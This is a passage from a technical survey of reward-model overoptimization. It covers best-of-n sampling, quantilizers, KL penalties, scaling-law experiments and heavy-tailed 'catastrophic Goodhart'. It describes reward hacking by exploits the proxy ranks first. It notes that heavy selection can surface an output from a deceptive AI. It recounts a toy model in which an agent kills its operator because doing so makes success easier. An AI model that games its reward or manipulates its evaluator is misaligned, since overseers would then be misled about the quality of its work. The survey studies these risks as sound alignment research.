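The 76% and 52% figures are worst cases, but KL-regularized fine-tuning can reach them. If all honest outputs have the same proxy reward and the exploit scores higher, the optimal policy keeps the honest outputs in their original proportions, and all of its divergence comes from making the exploit more likely. This could nearly happen on a task where the reward model gives almost the same score to every honest answer. If honest rewards vary a lot and the exploit scores only a little above the best of them, most of the divergence comes from making better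 honest outputs more likely.

### What the extra samples buy

How much quality the same samples add depends on how quality varies across the base policy's outputs. The usual reference case is a normal distribution. There the best of n draws averages about

(0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

standard deviations above the mean. This approximation comes from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, and it covers samples from 2 to 100 million.

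The double logarithm makes growth very slow. According to the exact values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a second sample adds 0.56 standard deviations and a third adds 0.28. The 11th adds about 0.05, and the 101st adds less than 0.004. But each of these samples adds almost the same risk, about e.

The table below combines the two effects. Its last column assumes that an exploit is 10 standard deviations worse than the average output and that e is 1 in 10,000.

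| Samples | Average best honest quality | Exploit chance, e = 1 in 10,000 | Exploit chance, e = 1 in a million | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 63% | 1.0% | −4.9 |

Average true quality peaks at about 250 samples, when best-of-n returns the exploit only 2.5% of the time. The halfway point, where best-of-n is as likely as not to return the exploit, takes about 28 times as many samples. With e at 1 in 100, the peak is at 5 samples and the halfway point at 69. With e at one in a million, they are at about 17,000 and 693,000. The halfway points in the first table are therefore much too high to use as limits on n. A worse exploit lowers the best n further. With e at 1 in 10,000, the best n falls from 250 to about 40 if the exploit is 100 standard deviations below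 average instead of 10.

This calculation overstates the quality gain from best-of-n because it assumes that the proxy ranks honest outputs perfectly. If proxy reward and true quality are jointly normal with correlation 0.5, every gain is half as large, so the best of 1,000 averages 1.6 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3.2. The risk doesn't fall, because the exploit still ranks first. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* also points out that for any correlation below 1, the top scorer on one measure becomes less likely to be the top scorer on the other as n grows. This matters less than it may seem, because the chosen output can be well above average without being the best.

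On some tasks, selecting among samples improves quality far more than it would if quality were normally distributed. If an honest answer is either right or wrong, and the base policy gets it right 10% of the time, 44 samples will include a right answer 99% of the time. Nearly all of the gain comes from those samples, so there is little reason to draw more.

### Does selection buy enough power to be worth it?

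LessWrong describes the quantilizer more as a theoretical tool than as a design someone could build. Language models make it possible to build one, because they supply a base distribution that anyone can sample from. Jermyn (2022) considers this possibility in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* and concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model.

His argument begins with the trusted base distribution, which nobody knows how to write down. A natural substitute is a model trained on human text, with a prompt asking how a good person would accomplish the task. A single sample from it is about as safe and as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve an open problem in quantum chemistry, because both outputs are rare under the base distribution.

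A user can get more out of the model by prompting it to write as an extremely capable person, or by drawing about 1/q samples and keeping the best. Jermyn thinks both methods become less safe as they become more powerful. With heavy selection, the model may write as a biologist having the best insight of her life, or as one more capable than anyone alive. It may also write as a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist, and Jermyn doesn't see how to prevent that.

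Jermyn also objects that sampling uses computation inefficiently. Picking from the top fraction q amounts to log₂(1/q) bits of optimization, since each bit halves the set of acceptable outputs. Ten bits take about 1,024 samples, and an eleventh takes another 1,024. He expects developers to get more from the same computation by using a larger model and training it for longer. He was not certain of his conclusion, though. Taylor's paper has a section on "targeted impact" that is meant to avoid the trade-off between power and safety, and Jermyn wrote that he couldn't follow it and asked for an explanation.

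An older argument, which a user posted on LessWrong in November 2021, uses bits to dismiss quantilizers altogether. It holds that a quantilizer with q = 2^−b performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that may use only b bits to specify its strategy. The proof has two directions:

1. Any strategy that takes b bits to write down turns up among random strategies with a probability of roughly 2^−b. A quantilizer with a slightly smaller q therefore does at least as well as the best such strategy.
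2. A fixed pseudo-random generator can list random strategies in order. One of the first few multiples of 2^b entries almost certainly falls in the top 2^−b of all strategies. Writing down its position takes about b bits, so the limited optimizer can do at least as well as that entry.

The post added that people at MIRI had already considered limiting an AI's output as a safety measure and were not satisfied with it, so quantilizers fail too.

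The replies focused on the word "random." Almost all random motor commands only make a coffee-making robot twitch on the floor, so q has to be extremely small before the robot does anything useful. But suppose people steer the robot by joystick and succeed half the time. A quantilizer that picks from the top 25% of their attempts makes coffee more reliably than they do. It is equivalent to a human imitator plus a superintelligence that controls only two bits of the imitator's randomness, which sounds less alarming than a superintelligence writing its own plan two bits long.

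In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n outputs and the reward model only picks one of them, so best-of-64 gives the reward model six bits of influence. Singling out an exploit that the language model writes once in a million samples takes about 20 bits. The reward model can still pick that exploit if it happens to be among the 64 outputs, but the chance of that is about 1 in 16,000.

The equivalence also holds only up to a constant number of bits. This is standard in this kind of theory, but each bit can double the risk. If the constant were 10 bits, the limited optimizer and the matching quantilizer could differ a thousandfold in how often they return the exploit.

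One commenter on Jermyn's post said that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't need heavy filtering, but were never supposed to be safer than the generative model they sample from. The commenter thought the trade-off between filtering and safety fairly unimportant compared with the possibility that the training distribution isn't safe, and suggested training a student model on filtered outputs to avoid drawing many samples each time.

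A small extension of the formulas helps to settle how much of Jermyn's argument survives. Suppose the base policy produces a rare, valuable answer with probability s, and only the exploit outranks it. Best-of-n returns the valuable answer with probability

(1 − e)^n − (1 − e − s)^n.

If the answer and the exploit are equally rare, the chance of returning the answer peaks at 25%, when best-of-n returns the exploit half the time. If the answer is 100 times as common as the exploit, then with the best n, it returns the answer about 95% of the time and the exploit 4.5% of the time. For an answer with a base probability of 1 in 10,000, that takes about 46,000 samples.

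So Jermyn is right that more selection brings more danger, but how much more depends on the ratio of s to e. Best-of-n can't improve that ratio, because it multiplies both probabilities by about n while they are small. Only a better base policy or a better proxy can improve it, which supports the commenter's emphasis on the training distribution. His objection about cost is stronger, at least for tasks this hard, since few developers would pay for 46,000 samples per answer.

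Another commenter proposed improving the model gradually. It would keep producing work that is only pretty good by its current standards, and developers would train it on the results, so its standards would slowly rise. Jermyn agreed that this might avoid a sudden jump to imitating a deceptive AI, but he didn't find it very comforting, because there could be a continuous path from a median human to a dangerous model. A simple calculation lends some support to his concern. If each round kept the best of ten outputs and the next model imitated them exactly, four rounds would be equivalent to best-of-10,000, and the probability of an exploit that ranks first would rise from one in a million to about 1%.

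### What if the exploit isn't on top, or nobody knows e?

All of these figures assume that the exploit outranks every honest output, and they change a great deal if it doesn't. Suppose 1% of honest outputs score higher than the exploit. Best-of-n then multiplies the exploit's probability by about n · 0.99^(n−1), which peaks at 37 near n = 100 and falls to 0.04 at n = 1,000. With enough samples, the exploit becomes less likely than under the base policy, because the samples almost always include an honest output that scores higher. A top-ranked exploit is therefore the worst case, but a realistic one, since a flaw in the reward model can give some outputs a higher score than any honest output.

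If designers knew that exploits ranked at the very top, they could discard the top. Altair (2023) raises this option in *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* For normally distributed scores, sampling between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles instead of from the whole top tenth lowers the average score by only about 0.02 standard deviations, and it removes any exploit confined to the top 0.1%. It doesn't protect against a harmful output that ranks slightly lower, so it can't replace Taylor's guarantee, which holds wherever the harm is in the ranking.

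The other assumption is that somebody knows e. If reviewers inspect m base-policy outputs and find no exploit, they can be 95% confident only that e is below about 3/m. After 3,000 clean outputs, e could still be 1 in 1,000, and best-of-64 could return the exploit 6% of the time. Getting that figure below 1% takes about 300 clean outputs for each sample in n, or about 19,000 for best-of-64, and the reviewers have to recognize the exploit when they see it. In the comments on Jermyn's post, one reader said that the quantilizer's guarantee requires an upper limit on hidden cost, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. The theorem needs only a finite average cost, but estimating an average that depends on very rare outputs is hard for the same reason.

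An average e can also mislead, because base rates differ between prompts. Suppose 1% of prompts have an exploit with e = 1 in 100 and the rest have none. On the vulnerable prompts, the exploit wins half the time at 69 samples, but the average e of 1 in 10,000 suggests that this would take about 6,900. At 6,900 samples, the exploit wins essentially every time on the vulnerable prompts but appears in only 1% of answers across all prompts, so an overall failure rate would hide the problem.

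Prompting is also a form of selection. Carey argued in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that a model like GPT-3 can count as a quantilizer over human text, but with q equal to the probability that a human would write the prompt. That probability is tiny for any specific prompt, so the guarantee is very weak. On this view, the e in the formulas has to be the exploit's probability given the actual prompt. A low exploit rate in ordinary text, or on easier prompts, is poor evidence about that probability.

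In long tasks, an agent may be unsafe even if its chance of taking a harmful action at each step is known and tiny. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote *Catastrophic Goodhart*, built a toy model of this in *The murderous shortcut* (2024). An agent must place a row of N bricks while a human operator stands by. At each step it picks at random from four actions: placing a normal brick, placing a wobbly brick, doing nothing, or killing the operator while placing a normal brick. Safety training has reduced the chance of killing to 1 in 10^20 per step. Capability training guarantees success, which Kwa models by keeping only the runs that complete the row.

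If both kinds of brick are acceptable, the operator is safe until the number of steps, N, is around 10^20. In a second version, the operator is clumsy and knocks the tower over if the agent has used a wobbly brick. Once he is dead, both kinds of brick work, so each remaining step doubles the number of ways to succeed. The odds that a successful run includes killing him are about 4 · 10^−20 · 2^N, which gives a probability of 4% at 60 steps, 60% at 65 and over 99% at 75.

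This doesn't contradict the quantilizer's bound. Only about 1 in 10^42 random runs of 75 steps succeeds in the second version, so keeping the successful ones is quantilization with q = 10^−42, and a limit of 10^42 times the base rate gives no protection. Best-of-n could never select this strongly, since no one can draw 10^42 samples, but reinforcement learning can reach behaviour that sampling from the base policy would never find. Kwa calls the assumptions unrealistic and says he finds the result more interesting than directly concerning. Still, it shows that the probability that matters for a long task is the exploit's share of successful runs. An action that makes success easier can appear in a large share of those runs even if it is almost absent from ordinary behaviour.

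## What do the measured overoptimization curves show?

When researchers optimize a language model against a learned reward model and score the results with a better judge, the judge's score usually rises, peaks and then falls. Unlike the formulas in the last section, these measurements don't require an exploit with a known base rate, because they start from trained reward models with whatever flaws training left in them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful set of these measurements at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), and most later studies compare their results with that set.

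### A gold model in place of people

To trace such a curve, researchers need to know the true reward at many levels of optimization. The differences between levels are small, so measuring them with human labels would be very expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large "gold" reward model, whose score they defined as the true reward. It had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions.

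The base policy in most experiments was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. It generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers held out 10% for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers left out two smaller ones that barely beat chance.

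They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored the outputs with the gold model. They shifted the scores to give the base policy an average of zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold score of 1 is one standard deviation above the base policy's average.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning experiments without a KL penalty, but measured the KL divergence from the base policy during training. The main reinforcement learning curve therefore describes fine-tuning without a penalty at increasing distances from the base policy. They tested the penalty separately.

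The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers under a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused sentence about a tornado. The proxy gave it 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. At 30,000 samples, the selected answer was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

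### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL behaves like a squared distance. They found that two simple formulas fit the gold score R well:

- best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants whose values differ by method and reward model. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial gain in gold score per unit of distance, and β determines how fast that rate falls as distance grows.

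The researchers chose these formulas by trying several on their own data, so a good fit is only weak evidence for them. The best-of-n formula also passed a harder test. They chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), then ran the experiment up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats), and the formula predicted the new results well. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the formula to the low-KL data and checked it on the rest. This is a weaker test because they had already used all the data to choose the formula.

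The reinforcement learning formula is certainly wrong very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixes the slope, but Gao and colleagues found that the new formula extrapolated much worse. They also had no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which grew roughly linearly with d at high KL, but a straight line did not predict it well enough.

### Where the curves peak

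The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning, the slope of αd − βd · ln d is α − β · ln d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β · exp(α/β − 1).

The paper gives its fitted constants only in charts, so this example uses illustrative round numbers. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats, or about 147 samples.

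| Samples | KL, in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 31 | 2.5 | 1.57 | 0.76 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The curve is very flat around its peak. Drawing 31 samples gives the same gold score as drawing 1,000, and that score is less than 5% below the peak. Since the peak is hard to locate and extra samples cost money, it makes sense to stop well before reaching it.

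The decline is also gradual. At 60,000 samples, best-of-n still has two-thirds of its peak gain. By contrast, in the last section's example of a top-ranked exploit with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, average true quality had fallen far below the base policy's by 10,000 samples. The measured curves look more like the result of many mild errors than of one rare disaster. However, an average can't rule out rare disasters, and a gold score doesn't record them separately.

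If α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = 4.06, or 16 nats, with a gold score of 1.01. This peak's position is very sensitive to the constants. If β were 10% smaller, the peak would move from 16 to 28 nats, while the best-of-n peak would move only from 4.0 to 4.9. A small error in the fit could therefore lead a developer to stop training far too early or too late.

### Reward model size, data and policy size

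Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and later peaks. With the policy and data held fixed, both best-of-n constants changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for all proxies, so only β changed with size, falling as the proxy grew. This pattern would let a developer train a few small reward models and estimate how far a larger one could be trusted.

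More comparisons also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, all of them improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Repeating the same data barely helped. Averaged across sizes, the loss on held-out pairs was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons, where random guessing gives 0.693. The researchers noted that larger models didn't pass the threshold much earlier than small ones, which contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, so the threshold may be specific to this setup.

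Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with equal held-out loss might withstand optimization equally well, whether that loss came from model size or from data. They found weak evidence for this. If true, it would be useful, because held-out loss is easy to measure.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This result was more surprising, since one might expect a larger policy to exploit flaws in the reward model sooner. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started with a higher gold score. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, though, and Gao and colleagues say that further study might find one.

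### Why reinforcement learning needs more KL

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the peak and to do damage. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step modifies the policy from the previous step, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

This fits the earlier finding that best-of-n is close to the KL-optimal trade-off, while trained policies often fall short of it. A policy can change in ways that increase its KL divergence without affecting either model's reward, such as by picking up a new habit of phrasing. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a good measure of optimization within one method but shouldn't be used to compare methods. For example, a limit of 10 nats is high for best-of-n but may be modest for PPO.

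The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score than when it is plotted against KL divergence. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores than best-of-n did, then reached a higher peak gold score. So its large KL divergence doesn't show that it was more harmful. For a developer who uses both methods, the proxy score is probably the better common scale.

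### What the KL penalty did

In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL distance from the base policy, the gold score was about the same for every penalty strength, including no penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller distance. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping and didn't improve the trade-off between gold score and KL.

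The KL penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence, as one would expect from the penalized objective. In this experiment it did not raise the gold reward, so the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that the result may depend heavily on the training settings, most of which were PPO defaults. Answering readers' questions in an online discussion of the paper, first author leogao said he was less confident in this result than in the others. He had some evidence that it failed under other settings, although he had also seen it hold in other environments.

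One reader found this result odd because two policies that the proxy scores differently at the same KL must be different policies, yet the gold model rates them the same. leogao had no firm explanation, but guessed that a penalized run takes many more steps to reach a given KL and that the extra steps "do something weird", perhaps exploiting the proxy further in a way that would disappear with a good enough reward model.

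PPO also complicates the comparison because it already discourages large changes from a recent version of the policy, which slows the growth of the total KL even when the explicit penalty is zero. The experiment therefore compared PPO with and without a KL penalty, and doesn't show how a KL penalty would compare with no restraint on policy changes.

If the result holds more widely, a KL penalty is useful mainly because it limits the distance. A developer still has to know what distance is safe, just as they would to decide when to stop an unpenalized run.

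### What a gold model leaves out

These experiments treat the gold model's preferences as the truth, so the curves measure only the errors a proxy makes in learning from the gold model's labels. They leave out the gap between people's labels and what the designers want, as when labelers preferred copied summaries. leogao wrote that this gap plausibly contains most of the difficulty of specifying what an AI system should do. The curves are therefore more likely to understate the problem than to overstate it.

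The gold model and the proxies were all GPT-3 models, so their errors may have been more alike than those of a reward model and a person. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a possible weakness of their method. They saw similar-looking curves in the WebGPT setting, but the published measurements all come from InstructGPT.

### Similar curves without a reward model

Some methods train a policy on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model to exploit. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the formula for the optimal KL-regularized policy and solves it for the reward:

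reward = penalty coefficient × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts this expression into the usual loss for training a reward model and adjusts the policy until its density ratios predict people's choices, so the policy also serves as the reward model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven penalty coefficients for each method. They measured the true reward as the share of 256 prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

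Win rates rose with KL and then fell, much as they had for reinforcement learning. Many runs did best after a quarter of a pass through the data, then got worse as their KL kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter models began to decline almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. A check with a different model (Gemma 2 2B) and dataset gave similar curves for DPO and SLiC.

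This effect of size is compatible with the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which larger reward models did better but policy size hardly mattered. In DPO the same network is both policy and reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the 2022 reinforcement learning formula to their win rates, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fit about as well, and the best-of-n formula has that form. Their data therefore support the use of d and the existence of a peak, but don't distinguish between the two formulas. The test was also less controlled than the original because people labelled the training pairs and GPT-4 judged the results, so some of the decline could come from disagreement between the two.

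The results also cast doubt on the idea that held-out loss predicts robustness. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward model's loss and accuracy had little relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models had both better reward-model metrics and higher win rates. The relation disappeared among models of the same size.

### How much optimization a dataset can support

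Gao and colleagues could describe the effect of reward model size with a clean formula but not the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula for data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, they find that the achievable gain in true reward grows like

√(min{log M, K}).

With little optimization, increasing KL helps but adding data doesn't. Once K passes roughly log M, only adding data helps.

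The argument uses a simplified model with a large set of possible responses, whose gold rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a new prompt with probability p, so p determines how much comparisons made for other prompts help with this one. The policy uses the M comparisons to pick a relevant response. Two limits apply to its expected gain over a base policy that has no information about the rewards.

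1. The KL budget sets one limit. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which earlier bounded hidden costs, works equally well for gains. For normally distributed rewards it says that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The best choice of t gives a limit of σ√(2K).
2. The data set the other. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the new prompt. Nothing is known about the rest, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than the best of the 2pM responses, which is at most σ√(2 · ln(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

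Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to these limits. Suppose the designers take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses the M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. For a new prompt, the policy applies a form of best-of-n, drawing up to e^K of the relevant responses from this list and returning the highest ranked. For large budgets, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. Noisy labels lower the gain at any budget but don't change its growth rate.

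The result suggests setting the budget K to about log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would then justify 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means ten times as many samples. If pM rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the upper limit set by the data rises only from 3.9σ to 4.5σ. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule is better for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing one from scratch.

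### Testing the data formula

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron family as the gold model. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts, giving 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 in total. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached.

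For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M, and 57.1% for M. So returns to data diminish very quickly. But ten data points can hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M, because the two curves differ by at most about 4% of their total rise over this range of M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The √(log M) curve had a statistically significant advantage only for the two larger proxies trained on noiseless labels.

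Aouad and colleagues repeated the test by reweighting the 8,192 samples to approximate the optimal KL-regularized policy, and the results were nearly identical to those for best-of-n. They didn't train a policy, so the agreement applies only to the policy that fine-tuning aims for. They propose testing policy training and human preferences next.

The rule for K is also less well supported than the formula for the gain, because the reported fits cover the height of each peak but not the KL at which it occurs.

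### Where the 2022 and 2026 results agree

In both studies, the gold score at first grows in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. The 2026 theory explains this growth and puts an upper limit on it. If gold rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, no method can gain more than 1.41 · d, so α in the best-of-n formula can't exceed 1.41. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning exceeds this limit near d = 0, where Gao and colleagues had already warned against using it.

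Past the peak, the gold score falls without limit in the 2022 formulas but stays flat in the 2026 formula once K exceeds log M. The flat part comes from an idealized proxy, which scores each response by its expected gold reward given the data. Optimizing such a proxy harder can't lower the gold reward on average. Real reward models aren't ideal in this way, and the 2026 upper limit is compatible with any decline below it, so the 2022 curves remain the better guide to the shape of the decline.

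The formulas agree about the peak if α stays constant as data grow and β shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log M). The 2022 best-of-n curve then peaks at a KL proportional to log M, with a height proportional to √(log M), as the 2026 study proposes. Gao and colleagues measured both constants at different data sizes but found no trend as clean as the one for reward model size. Their threshold of about 2,000 comparisons also fits poorly with the single smooth curve that Aouad and colleagues draw starting from 600, perhaps because newer and larger proxies need fewer comparisons to beat chance.

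### Other replications, and exceptions

The basic pattern also appears in models other than OpenAI's. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used open models from the Pythia family and reproduced the trends for reward model size and data size with best-of-n, and the trend for data size with PPO. For the best-of-n runs, the researchers had to flip 25% of the labels because overoptimization was otherwise hard to see at the sample counts they could run. A developer with a decent reward model and a modest n may never reach the declining part of the curve.

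*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) similarly found that a smaller dataset gave a less accurate proxy, and PPO began to overoptimize earlier. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found less overoptimization with each new round of reward model training, though the gains levelled off after about three rounds.

The pattern also appears when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that each answer should meet. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions reached its best gold score, 31.2%, after about 240 training steps. By step 600 the gold score had slipped, while the proxy had risen to 72%. On science questions the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. Both tests used questions outside the training distribution, where the researchers found the most damage.

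In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied reward models that read two stories and write a verdict on which is better. They trained policies with an online form of DPO, in which a proxy judge compares new pairs of stories from the current policy. They used a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold model. Larger proxy judges generally led to better stories, even when the judge was larger than the policy, in line with the 2022 result on reward model size.

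Another of their results fits Gao and colleagues' 2022 findings less well. When the judge model generated reasoning before its verdict, larger policies peaked earlier: the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130, the 4-billion one at about step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of training. Gao and colleagues found no such difference, but they measured the peak in KL rather than steps, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

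Judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained by the less accurate judges reached a higher gold peak. Together with the DPO results, this suggests that held-out accuracy poorly predicts how well a reward model will withstand optimization. However, the gold judge also answered without reasoning, which may have biased it toward policies trained by answer-only judges. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one from the answer-only side in 42, which is too close to an even split to resolve the question.

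Raychev and colleagues also varied the penalty coefficient for one of the answer-only judges. The weakest penalty gave the best gold ratings, and they saw no general decline as the penalty weakened. All of these runs had a recorded KL below 1 nat, so they may have covered only the rising part of the curve.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that allows for four curve shapes: steady improvement, a rise and fall, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. A legal reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) may be a case of immediate decline. Between training steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The recorded KL stayed below 0.01 nats throughout. Training software often records KL per token, so the divergence over a whole answer could be much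 larger, but a developer relying on the recorded figure would have had no warning.

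## Why does true quality fall after a peak in some cases and not in others?

True reward falls after a peak when outputs with extremely high proxy rewards are worse, on average, than outputs that score slightly lower. Whether an imperfect proxy has this flaw depends on how often very large errors occur and whether they occur mostly among bad outputs.

### Selecting noise and leaving familiar territory

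Gao and colleagues explain their curves with David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy of the causes of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, so choosing a high scorer partly means choosing lucky noise. If both parts are normally distributed with mean zero, an output with proxy reward p has an average true reward of

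p · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

Suppose the true reward has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 3, which gives the correlation of 0.5 used in an earlier example. Outputs that score 4 have an average true reward of 1, and those that score 8 have an average of 2. The shortfall grows with the score, but the average true reward keeps rising.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and it keeps doing so at lengths where adding more no longer helps. Gao and colleagues observed optimized policies writing very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

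The gold scores in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" did fall, so normal, independent noise can't be the whole explanation. The paper attributes the decline, which the β term describes, mostly to extremal effects. It infers regressional effects from the difference between the proxy's initial slope and α. This is an interpretation, since the experiments didn't measure the two effects separately, and the paper acknowledges that noise with a different distribution could also produce a decline.

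The taxonomy's two other categories are causal and adversarial Goodhart. Causal Goodhart covers features that accompany quality without producing it, and Gao and colleagues expected it to look like regressional Goodhart in their data. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

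### Heavy-tailed error and catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and colleagues studied errors that aren't normally distributed. They proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies get essentially no more of it than the base policy does. Kwa and colleagues call this lack of improvement "catastrophic Goodhart", although the resulting policy can be as good as the base policy.

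The proof makes extreme errors slightly more common. Take a large threshold t and raise the probability of an error above t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these errors is worth more than t points, so the average error rises by at least about c. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) · ln(1/P(error > t)).

If the error is heavy-tailed, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. With an exponential tail, the logarithm equals t and the KL divergence stays near c, which is 10 in the table.

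| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL if the tail is 1/t³, in nats | KL if the tail is e^(−t), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed column, the average proxy reward rises by about 15 points in every row. If the model produced errors above 100,000 ten times as often, in 0.1% of outputs, the average would rise by 150 points, with a KL divergence of 0.027 nats. If the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the √(2K) limit from the last section means its average can rise or fall by at most 0.07 at 0.0024 nats.

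The result for abstract distributions also applies to language models because a model builds its output by appending tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of finished texts is the output distribution of some policy.

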